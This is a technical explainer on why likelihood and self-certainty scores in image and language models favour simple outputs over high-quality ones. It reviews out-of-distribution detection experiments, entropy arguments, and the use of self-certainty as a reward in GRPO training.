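# Why maximizing a model's own likelihood rewards simplicity over quality

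## What do likelihood and self-certainty measure?

A generative model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that learns the statistics of a collection of images, texts or sounds and then produces new ones. Given an image or a sentence, most such models can also compute its likelihood, which is how probable it is under the statistics they have learned. Researchers have long used likelihood to compare models and to flag inputs unlike the training data. Since 2025, a growing number of papers have also used it, or a related measure of confidence, as a reward in training. The model produces several answers, and a formula scores each one from the model's own probabilities, without a human judge or answer key. An update then makes the high-scoring answers more common.

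Likelihood and self-certainty depend heavily on how simple an output is. A flat grey image can outscore a good photograph, and a sentence that repeats itself can outscore a correct proof.

### How a model scores an output

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model predicts one token at a time: at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, taking into account the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these. If three successive tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the text has probability 0.36. Products of thousands of such numbers become unmanageably small, so in practice one adds logarithms:

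$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Some image models also compute likelihood by multiplying conditional probabilities, one pixel at a time. Each probability is at most 1, so adding a token to a text can never raise the product, and long texts tend to score lower than short ones. Many scores therefore divide the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens.

A normalizing flow takes another route. It is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image into a point $z$ in a space with a simple known distribution, usually a Gaussian. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, give the standard change-of-variables formula:

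$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \log |\det J_f(x)|$$

The first term is the Gaussian density at $f(x)$, the point to which $f$ maps the image. The second term corrects for stretching, where $J_f$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. If $f$ doubles all distances along a line, it spreads a small neighbourhood of $x$ over twice the length, so the density at $x$ is twice the Gaussian density at $f(x)$. The result is a probability density, not a probability, so it can exceed 1 and has no upper limit.

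Diffusion models produce images by removing noise in many small steps. Training mixes a real image with Gaussian noise, $z = \alpha x + \sigma\epsilon$, and teaches the network to predict $\epsilon$ from $z$. The exact likelihood would require a sum over every path from noise to the image, so the usual approach bounds it. The bound on $-\log p(x)$ that Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021) use in *Variational Diffusion Models* has three parts: how far the fully noised image still is from pure noise, the cost of recovering exact pixel values from a barely noised image, and the denoising error at all the levels in between. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, write the bound compactly as

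$$-\log p(x) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \,\|\hat\epsilon(z_\lambda;\lambda) - \epsilon\|^2 \, d\lambda + c$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's guess and $\lambda$ the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. An image gets a high likelihood bound if the network can remove noise from it accurately at every noise level. (An exact value is also available, by treating generation as a continuous flow, but *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that training on it would mean solving a differential equation at every optimization step.)

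People who want good-looking images rarely train on this bound unmodified. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), the paper that made the method popular, dropped the weights that the bound prescribes, so that errors at very low noise counted for less, and the samples improved. Flow matching, a closely related method that learns the velocity carrying noise to data, also gives these errors less weight. Kingma and Gao show that its common form multiplies the error at each noise level by $e^{-\lambda/2}$. At $\lambda = 4$, where the signal has about 55 times the power of the noise, an error counts only 0.14 times as much as at $\lambda = 0$, whereas the likelihood bound weights the two equally. They also prove that a weighting that falls steadily with $\lambda$, as this one does, is equivalent to the likelihood bound for images with noise added.

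Kingma and colleagues point out that likelihood is sensitive to fine detail and exact pixel values, while perceptual quality depends on coarse patterns and global consistency.

### Likelihood as code length

Log-likelihood also measures code length. If a sender and receiver share a model, the best code for an item of probability $p(x)$ takes about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so more probable items have shorter codes. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten.

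For images, researchers usually divide the code length by the number of pixel values and report bits per dimension. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. Each number takes 8 bits uncompressed. A model that reaches 3 bits per dimension on one of these images encodes it in 9,216 bits. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two images adds up to about 307 bits, which means the model assigns one image about $2^{307}$ times the probability of the other.

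The entropy of a distribution is the average code length of its own samples:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

If a model has three possible outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their code lengths are 1, 1.737 and 2.322 bits. Their average, weighted by probability, is the entropy, 1.485 bits. For long outputs, nearly all samples have a code length close to the entropy. Information theorists call the set of such outputs the typical set.

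Suppose now that the data come from a distribution $q$ while the code was built for $p$. The average message is then longer than it had to be. The excess is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and much of what follows depends on which distribution comes first.

### Self-certainty

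Likelihood looks only at the tokens a text actually contains. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that uses the whole next-token distribution. They wanted a cheap way to pick the best of many sampled answers, and they measured how far each prediction lies from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability:

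$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -\log|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log p(v)$$

Self-certainty is the average of this quantity over all positions in the answer. It is zero when the prediction at every position is uniform, and it grows as the predictions become more peaked.

Some papers get the signs in this formula wrong. A vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 is enough to check them. With natural logarithms, $\log 4 = 1.386$ and the average of the four log-probabilities is $-1.816$, so the formula gives $-1.386 + 1.816 = 0.430$. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula with both signs reversed, which gives $-0.430$. A KL divergence cannot be negative, and a reward computed that way would favour the flattest predictions. The self-certainty values reported in the paper are positive and rise during training,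 so the error seems to be in the text and not in the code. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula correctly, but a summary table adds $\log|V|$ instead of subtracting it, which would give 3.202. That error is harmless in training, because adding the same constant to every score does not change how the scores compare.

Self-certainty is often described as another way of rewarding low entropy. The two are related, but they are not interchangeable. Negative entropy is, up to a constant, the KL divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,U)$, and it weights each token by the model's own probability for it. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, including those the model would never produce. Consider two predictions over four tokens:

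| Score (natural logarithms) | A: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B: 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Negative entropy | −0.17 | −0.71 |
| Log-probability of the sampled token | −0.03 or −4.61 | −0.69, −0.70 or −6.91 |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 0.96 | 0.002 |

Prediction A strongly favors one token. Prediction B splits its probability evenly between two, so most people would call it less certain. Negative entropy also scores B lower, as does the gap between the top two tokens' probabilities, another reward in use. Self-certainty scores B higher because B gives the remaining tokens almost no probability.

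In a real vocabulary, almost all tokens are in this tail. Early in the training runs of Jin and colleagues, self-certainty was 23.8. Their Qwen-family model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and at that size a score of 23.8 puts the geometric mean of the token probabilities below $10^{-15}$. The score mostly measures how little probability the model gives to tokens it would almost never write. It also has no upper bound, whereas negative entropy cannot exceed zero.

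The third row of the table also differs in that its score depends on which token was drawn. Under prediction A the score is usually −0.03 and occasionally −4.61. Its average is $0.97 \times (-0.030) + 0.03 \times (-4.605) = -0.17$, exactly the negative entropy. The log-probability of the sampled token is thus a noisy estimate of negative entropy, whereas self-certainty measures a different quantity.

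### Two objectives that sound alike

"Maximizing likelihood" can mean two nearly opposite things.

Ordinary training maximizes the likelihood of given data. If the data follow a distribution $q$, the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The model cannot change the first term. At best, it can reduce the second to zero by matching the data. This includes matching rare items, because the second term is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything in the data.

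Now let the samples come from the model itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p(x)] = \sum_x p(x)\log p(x) = -H(p)$$

The data have dropped out. What remains is the model's own entropy with a minus sign, so rewarding a model for the likelihood of its own samples means minimizing entropy. The three-outcome example makes the difference visible. Suppose the data really do occur with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and compare three models:

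| Model's probabilities | Average log-likelihood of its own samples (bits) | Average log-likelihood of the data (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.485 | −1.485 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.922 | −1.822 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −∞ |

Every step down the table improves the first score and worsens the second. The self-likelihood reward reaches its maximum of zero when all the probability is on a single outcome. That could be any of the three, but training that starts from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 moves toward the first because it is already the most likely. The objective doesn't measure whether that outcome is any good. For a model that outputs densities, the reward has no maximum, because the density can keep growing as the samples get closer together.

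For texts, the identity holds for the total log-likelihood. But the score is usually an average per token, which the model can also raise by changing the length of its answers or by adding passages that are easy to predict.

### From a score to a training signal

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on such scores. The model, here called the policy $\pi$, produces outputs, each output receives a reward $r$, and the update raises the probability of outputs with high rewards. To keep the policy from drifting too far, many methods subtract a penalty for its distance from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before this training:

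$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If the rewards stay fixed, the best policy is known to be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, a result He and colleagues take as their starting point. When the reward is the log-probability under the reference model and $\beta = 1$, this solution squares the old probabilities and rescales them, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the entropy falls from 1.485 to 1.231 bits. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the first outcome rises to 99.6 per cent. This concentration on outputs that were already likely is called sharpening. The penalty limits how much sharpening happens in one round but does not reverse it. In actual training, the reward also changes with the model, so the sharpened probabilities feed into the next round of scores.

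Most of the language-model experiments use one particular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model generates a group of answers, 64 in that paper and often 7 to 16 in later work. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

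This result, called the advantage, applies to every token of the answer. Training makes tokens more probable in answers with a positive advantage and less probable in other answers, within limits that keep each update small.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that replaces $r$ with self-certainty and changes little else. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar substitution with negative entropy in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026) still starts from mean self-certainty, but explores ways to use it more selectively.

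When GRPO uses these rewards, it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. This cancels differences between prompts, such as when one question naturally has short, predictable answers and another has long, intricate ones. But a difference in simplicity between two answers to the same question directly affects the update.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives trivial differences in confidence as much weight as large ones. Four answers with self-certainty 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four answers at 2.00, 2.02, 2.04 and 2.06. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when the reward is simply right or wrong, every advantage is zero if all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, and only the KL penalty still acts. Confidence scores almost never tie, so there is almost always a most confident answer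 to reinforce, even on a question that the model already gets right every time.

It is not obvious that GRPO with self-certainty must lower entropy. GRPO treats each score as a constant and does not differentiate through it. For a log-likelihood reward this makes no difference on average, because the omitted term is the expected gradient of $\log p$, which is zero. But self-certainty at a given position is the same whichever token the model draws there. If answers were one token long, all the answers in a group would get the same score, and the reward would give no gradient. In longer answers, the reward can work only by favouring earlier tokens that lead to more peaked predictions later.

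In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that self-certainty reduces entropy, but their proof follows the gradient of the score itself, and GRPO takes a different step. Their proof for the length-normalized log-likelihood fits the reinforcement-learning setting better, although it assumes an idealized policy with a separate parameter for every output. Their measurements are more persuasive than either proof. The policy's entropy fell steadily whether they trained with self-certainty, negative token entropy or log-likelihood.

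## Do image models really score simpler images higher?

The first evidence came from a failed safety check for image classifiers. A classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles will also label a picture of something else, often confidently. An old proposal was to train a generative model on the same photographs and ignore the classifier's answer whenever the generative model gives the picture a low likelihood. This works only if pictures from an unfamiliar source, known as out-of-distribution inputs, get low likelihoods. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested that assumption by training Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View.

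The model assigned higher likelihood to the SVHN house numbers than to unseen CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers took 2.389 bits per dimension on average and the photographs 3.464, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. Training a Glow on SVHN instead reduced the average for house numbers only to 2.057.

The whole distribution of SVHN scores was higher, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left it almost unchanged. PixelCNN, which predicts one pixel at a time, also scored SVHN higher, as did a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an image into a compact description and reconstructs the image from it. So did a Glow trained on celebrity faces and another trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. But the Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10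 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, so being unfamiliar is not enough to make an image score high.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tried two artificial inputs on the CIFAR-10 model. A uniform grey image took 0.589 bits per dimension, far less than images from any of the real collections. Random pixels took 15.773, nearly twice the 8 bits they take uncompressed.

### From flat colour to noise

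House numbers and animal photographs differ in many ways besides simplicity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, therefore compared twelve collections at once. These are some of the averages from PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, after training on CIFAR-10:

| Images | Average log-likelihood per pixel value |
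|---|---|
| One constant colour | −0.25 |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | −0.43 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −0.55 |
| Clothing on a black background (FashionMNIST) | −0.83 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | −1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training | −2.21 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | −2.42 |
| Traffic signs | −2.51 |
| Random noise | −8.22 |

To measure simplicity, they compressed every image as a PNG file, a lossless format in which flat areas and repeated patterns take little space. The correlation between file size and log-likelihood was −0.96 for PixelCNN++ and −0.94 for Glow. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was −0.77. These figures pool all the collections, from blank squares to pure noise, and such extremes can make a correlation look very strong. They don't show whether simplicity would also lead the model to rank one ordinary photograph above another.

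When one SVHN image and one CIFAR-10 image are drawn at random, the SVHN image has the higher likelihood about 92 per cent of the time under either model, and the smaller PNG file about as often. For these two collections, file size predicts the ranking about as well as anything could. Traffic signs have smaller files than CIFAR-10 photographs in about 64 per cent of pairs, but higher likelihoods in only about 40 per cent. The face photographs show the same mismatch. Likelihood therefore also reflects some of what the model learned about its training photographs, not just file size.

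Serrà and colleagues also changed complexity directly. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels in blocks 2 pixels wide, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, and enlarged the result to the original size each time. At 32 the whole image is a single colour. Likelihood rose at every step, and they concluded that complexity must be responsible, reasoning that nothing else had changed. But contrast had also fallen, because averaging random pixels pulls them toward middle grey. Single values have a standard deviation of about 74 brightness levels out of 256, while averages over a 32 by 32 block have one of about 2. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that greying real images, which mainly lowers their contrast, raises their likelihood.

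An experiment by Lu and colleagues better separates the effects of contrast and unpredictable detail. They added faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The SVHN images now scored below the CIFAR-10 photographs instead of above them. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, with pixel values from 0 to 1. But the variance of the SVHN pixels rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or less than 2 brightness levels. Contrast was practically unchanged and still lower than in CIFAR-10, but the noise had added unpredictable detail. Even the best possible code needs about 2.75 bits per value for noise of that strength, more than the 2.389 bits that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for clean SVHN images.

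### The ranking within a single collection

Lu and colleagues mainly study how images rank within one collection. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test photographs from most to least likely under several networks, including some not built to compute likelihoods. For PixelCNN++ and iGPT, a transformer that predicts images pixel by pixel, the score is the usual sum of log-probabilities. For diffusion, they used a model that Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli released with *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*.

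I-JEPA and DINOv2 needed another approach. These networks are encoders: they turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, that other programs can use for recognition, and they cannot generate images. Lu and colleagues score them with a generalization of the stretching term in the flow formula. For a flow, that term is the logarithm of a determinant. An encoder has fewer outputs than inputs, so its matrix of derivatives has no determinant, but it does have singular values $\sigma_i$, and one can add their logarithms:

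$$\sum_{i} \log \sigma_i(J_f(x))$$

*Beyond Generative Priors* (2026), which uses the same quantity under the name JEPA-SCORE, explains that each singular value measures how strongly the encoder amplifies small changes to the image in one direction. The link to density comes from assuming that the features of the training images form a roughly Gaussian cloud. To give them that shape, the encoder has to stretch crowded regions of image space more than sparse ones, so strong stretching at an image suggests that many similar images surround it. The resulting score need not be a true probability density, and Lu and colleagues use it only to rank the images.

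They compared each order with two measures of simplicity that don't use a neural network. One is the image's JPEG file size, and the other is the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare ranks, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Positive values mean that simpler images score higher.

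| Network | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | Correlation with smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

These results answer the doubt about Serrà's pooled correlations, because the relation holds in every row among photographs from a single source, with no blank squares or noise images. The strength of the bias varies widely, though, and depends a good deal on how simplicity is measured. For PixelCNN++, the correlation is 0.90 with one measure and 0.55 with another. A rank correlation of 0.58 also accounts for only about a third of the variation in ranks.

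The networks' scores also correlate with one another. The correlation is 0.89 between the diffusion model and PixelCNN++, and 0.75 between iGPT and each of them. I-JEPA's correlations are lower, at 0.46 with the diffusion model and 0.49 with iGPT, but they are perhaps the most surprising because I-JEPA computes no pixel probabilities.

An earlier study, *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019), found a similar pattern in generative adversarial networks, which are image generators that learn by competing with a classifier. The most likely images tended to show small objects on large, plain backgrounds. The study also rated the most likely images as high in quality and the least likely as low, so a simple image is not necessarily a poor one.

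DINOv2 is the exception. On CIFAR-10, its ranking has almost no relation to those of the diffusion model (−0.05), PixelCNN++ (−0.07) or iGPT (−0.02), although it correlates at 0.42 with I-JEPA. Lu and colleagues attribute this to resolution, because DINOv2 learned from much larger images and they had to enlarge the 32-by-32 photographs for it. But they also enlarged them for I-JEPA and the diffusion model, which kept the bias, so resolution cannot be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues suggest that something particular to DINOv2 also contributes. Their explanation is supported by results on the larger ImageNet photographs, where DINOv2 agrees more closely with the other networks. The three networks correlate with each other at 0.54 to 0.57 and with JPEG simplicity at 0.51 to 0.66. The text presents this as a result for ImageNet, but the figure caption describes images from one class,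 eagles, so the check may cover only that class.

### Training only on complex images

Simple images might score high only because the training data contain many of them. To test this, Lu and colleagues used a trained model to find the tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest likelihood, which are mostly cluttered and heavily textured, and trained a new model on those 5,000 images alone. They also trained on only the single least likely image, which was the same under iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow.

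The table shows how closely each ranking matches the one from the same network trained on the full collection. Where there are two numbers, they come from two different points in training.

| Network | Trained on the least likely 10% | Trained on one image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.03 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Glow | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.48 |

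The 10 per cent experiment is convincing. Even after training without simple images, all three networks ranked the test images in nearly the same order as before, with the simple ones ranked highest.

Training on a single image gives more mixed results. iGPT's ranking is practically random before training, but training on one complicated photograph is enough to produce almost the full ranking. PixelCNN++ fails the test. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfits the colour and texture of its one image, and its top-ranked images do resemble that image. Glow passes, but its ranking before training already correlates at 0.48 with its ranking afterwards, so part of the ranking comes from the architecture rather than training.

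The training data may still matter. Even a very cluttered photograph has many neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and a model can learn that regularity from it. But the experiments do rule out the explanation that simple images score high because the model has seen a lot of them. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli had reported a compatible result for their diffusion model, whose log-probabilities do not depend on which particular images they train it on.

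### Newer image models

Much of this evidence comes from architectures that few people now use to make pictures. The widely used text-to-image systems Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX rely on rectified flow, a form of flow matching that connects noise and images along straight lines. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) trained such models on small images and computed likelihoods for held-out photographs. The photographs with the highest likelihoods were visibly simple, and those with the lowest were complex.

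For likelihood itself, they show only a set of example images with their file sizes. They also report rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91 on held-out images from three collections, but these compare file size with the model's error in recovering an image from a mixture of image and noise. Simple images have smaller errors. Because the likelihood bound for diffusion models is built from similar errors, these correlations suggest that likelihood also favors simple images, but they don't measure that bias.

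In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) report that a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10 still gives an SVHN image a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 photograph in about 90 per cent of random pairs, slightly below the 92 per cent found in 2019. The images with the highest likelihoods have constant backgrounds, and the relation between likelihood and PNG size also holds within the CIFAR-10 test set.

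They also scored deliberately damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. This is closer to a controlled test than comparing two collections, because the subjects stay the same. Blurred photographs (Gaussian blur) have a higher likelihood than clean ones in about 80 per cent of random pairs, and photographs with reduced contrast do in 81 per cent. With added Gaussian noise, the figure is close to zero. So damage can raise or lower the score, depending on whether it removes or adds detail, though pixelation doesn't fit this pattern. It removes detail, yet pixelated photographs score higher than clean ones in only 39 per cent of pairs.

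All of these models are small and work directly on pixels. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX generate a compressed representation, which a separate decoder turns into an image. Rao and Moyer trained one model of that kind, but they note that their correction for image complexity does not apply to it. The bias clearly appears in both Glow and flow matching models, but its size in a full text-to-image system is less certain.

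*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same pattern in recordings of the brain's electrical activity, where completely flat segments get the highest likelihoods.

### High scores for images that the model never makes

In all these experiments the researchers supplied the images and the model only scored them. When the model generates its own images, it doesn't produce house numbers, even though it gives them such high likelihoods. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that samples from flows and diffusion models resemble the training data and never the simpler images from other datasets that score higher. A flow trained on FashionMNIST even gives the clothes it generates notably lower likelihoods than it gives handwritten digits.

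The two facts are compatible because likelihood here is a density at a single point. How often a model produces a certain kind of image also depends on how much of the space of possible images that kind occupies, and very simple images occupy very little. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 can therefore produce pictures that look like CIFAR-10, even though a plain grey square would score nearly 9,000 bits better than a typical photograph.

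## Why does simplicity raise likelihood?

Researchers have offered several explanations, and some of them can be true at the same time. They cover both what any model must do and what particular networks happen to learn.

### Entropy limits the average score

The average log-likelihood of data from a distribution $q$ under a model $p$ is $-H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. The entropy term doesn't affect training, but it does affect the comparison when one model scores two collections. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that this term is why simple data from another distribution can outscore the training data.

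Suppose a model perfectly fits its training photographs, which have an entropy of 3.0 bits per dimension. Their average log-likelihood is then −3.0. A foreign collection of images has an entropy of only 1.5, and the model's poor fit to it adds a divergence of 0.8, so its average log-likelihood is −1.5 − 0.8 = −2.3. Even a perfect model of the photographs can therefore assign a higher average log-likelihood to the foreign images.

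The measurements of Nalisnick and colleagues allow a partial check on real data. A Glow trained on the SVHN house numbers encodes them in 2.057 bits per dimension. Their entropy is at most that, because no model can average fewer bits than the entropy of the data. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389 bits per dimension for the house numbers, which is at least 0.33 more than their entropy, or about 1,020 extra bits per image. Even so, it uses fewer bits on them than on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which take 3.464 bits per dimension.

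The argument so far concerns averages, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to extend it to single images. If the difference between the two log-likelihoods has mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a random simple image has a higher likelihood than a random complex one with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. Here $\mu$ is about 3,300 bits, so if $\sigma$ were 1,000 bits, the probability would be at least 91 per cent.

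The decomposition is an identity, so no experiment can refute it. It is harder to determine how much of the gap comes from entropy and how much from fit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem measure neither term, because estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions is an unsolved problem. The figure of 3.464 bits for CIFAR-10 is only an upper bound on its entropy.

Adding noise makes the effect of entropy easier to measure, because the entropy of the noise is known. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to SVHN images of house numbers and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Once the standard deviation passed about 0.01, with pixel values from 0 to 1, nearly all the house numbers scored below the CIFAR-10 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0104 has an entropy of 3.46 bits per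 value, and adding it to an independent image cannot reduce that entropy. At about that strength, no model could encode the noisy house numbers in fewer bits than Glow uses for CIFAR-10, so entropy alone is enough to explain the reversal.

It may not be enough for the weaker noise that Lu and colleagues used, which also reversed the ranking. That noise guarantees only 2.75 bits, so the rest must come from the house numbers themselves or from a worse fit. Kim and Yoon's theorem has the same gap. It shows that noise raises a lower bound on the photographs' lead, but that bound omits the divergence between the noisy images and the model.

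Kim and Yoon also gave a flow only noise, using stronger noise in place of images that a separate network scored as less similar to the training set. This separated the collections about as well as noisy images did, and they conclude that entropy matters more than content. But the similarity scores already separated the collections almost perfectly, so the flow only had to rank weak noise above strong noise.

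Entropy explains why a varied, detailed collection cannot score high, but it doesn't explain why a network comes so close to the limit set by entropy on a grey square it has never seen. A collection that repeats one random-noise image forever has zero entropy, because nothing about the next image is uncertain. The same is true of a collection that repeats one grey square. Yet Glow needs nearly 16 bits per value for a random-noise image and only 0.589 for a grey square. Since both collections have the same entropy, the whole difference is due to divergence.

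### Contrast and curvature

Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier proposed an explanation that relies on contrast. They approximate the log-likelihood around a point $x_0$ by a quadratic function and average it over each collection. If both collections have their mean at $x_0$, the constant and linear terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

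Here $p^*$ is the training distribution and $q$ is the foreign one, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$. The term $\nabla^2 \log p$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood. If the log-likelihood peaks near $x_0$, the curvature is negative, and data closer to the peak have higher likelihood.

The assumption of equal means holds only roughly. At some pixel values, the averages for SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ by nearly 38 of the 256 brightness levels. The quadratic approximation is also reliable only close to $x_0$, and real images lie far from the average image.

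To work out the curvature, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image. It still scored SVHN higher than CIFAR-10. For this model, the formula reduces to comparing the variances in each colour channel. Summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, the variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Because SVHN has less variance in all three channels, the formula predicts a higher score for it whatever the model's weights are. The formula also correctly predicts that greying an image raises its likelihood, and that a model trained on ImageNet, which has the highest variance, scores the other collections higher than ImageNet.

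Lu and colleagues' noise experiment counts against the variance explanation, because the noise reversed the ranking but left contrast practically unchanged. They conclude that variance cannot explain the effect and that a quadratic approximation is far too coarse. Pixel-by-pixel variance does fail to explain this result, but a quadratic approximation might still work.

In a Gaussian model of two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.99 between them, the variance is 1.99 along the direction of their shared brightness and only 0.01 along the direction of their difference. Halving the variance of data that match the model, as greying would, raises their average log-likelihood by 0.5. Adding independent noise of variance 0.01 to each pixel then raises the variance of each pixel only from 0.50 to 0.51, but it lowers the average log-likelihood by slightly more than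 0.5. This is because the noise triples the variance of the difference, from 0.005 to 0.015, which is above the model's 0.01. The noisy data therefore score slightly below the original data, even though their contrast is lower.

The quadratic formula is exact for a Gaussian, so it predicts this reversal. The mistake is reducing the covariance matrices to one variance per channel, which discards the covariance between neighbouring pixels.

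### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked at what the layers of a flow learn to do. In Glow and the older RealNVP, each layer leaves part of the image, $x_{\mathrm{id}}$, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

$$y = (x_{\mathrm{change}} + t(x_{\mathrm{id}})) \odot e^{s(x_{\mathrm{id}})}$$

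A small network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. The values of $s$ add up to the layer's stretching term, so larger values raise the likelihood. But a large $s$ also magnifies what is left after the shift, which moves $y$ away from the centre of the Gaussian, where density is highest. Large scales therefore raise the likelihood overall only when $-t$ is an accurate guess at the pixels in $x_{\mathrm{change}}$.

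In a common arrangement, the two groups of pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the network can predict each pixel from its neighbors. A flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on images of clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits equally well. The scales were largest in flat areas, where a black pixel has black pixels all around it.

They then tried to make this harder. When each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other half, the flow still reconstructed digits almost perfectly after the first layer. A network trained only on clothing cannot infer the top of a digit from the bottom, but the first layer had encoded information about one half in the other. So they forced that information to pass through three layers before the flow could use it. In a separate experiment, they narrowed the networks that compute $s$ and $t$. Either change made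 clothing score higher than digits. For a flow trained on celebrity faces, the gap shrank, but house numbers still scored slightly higher.

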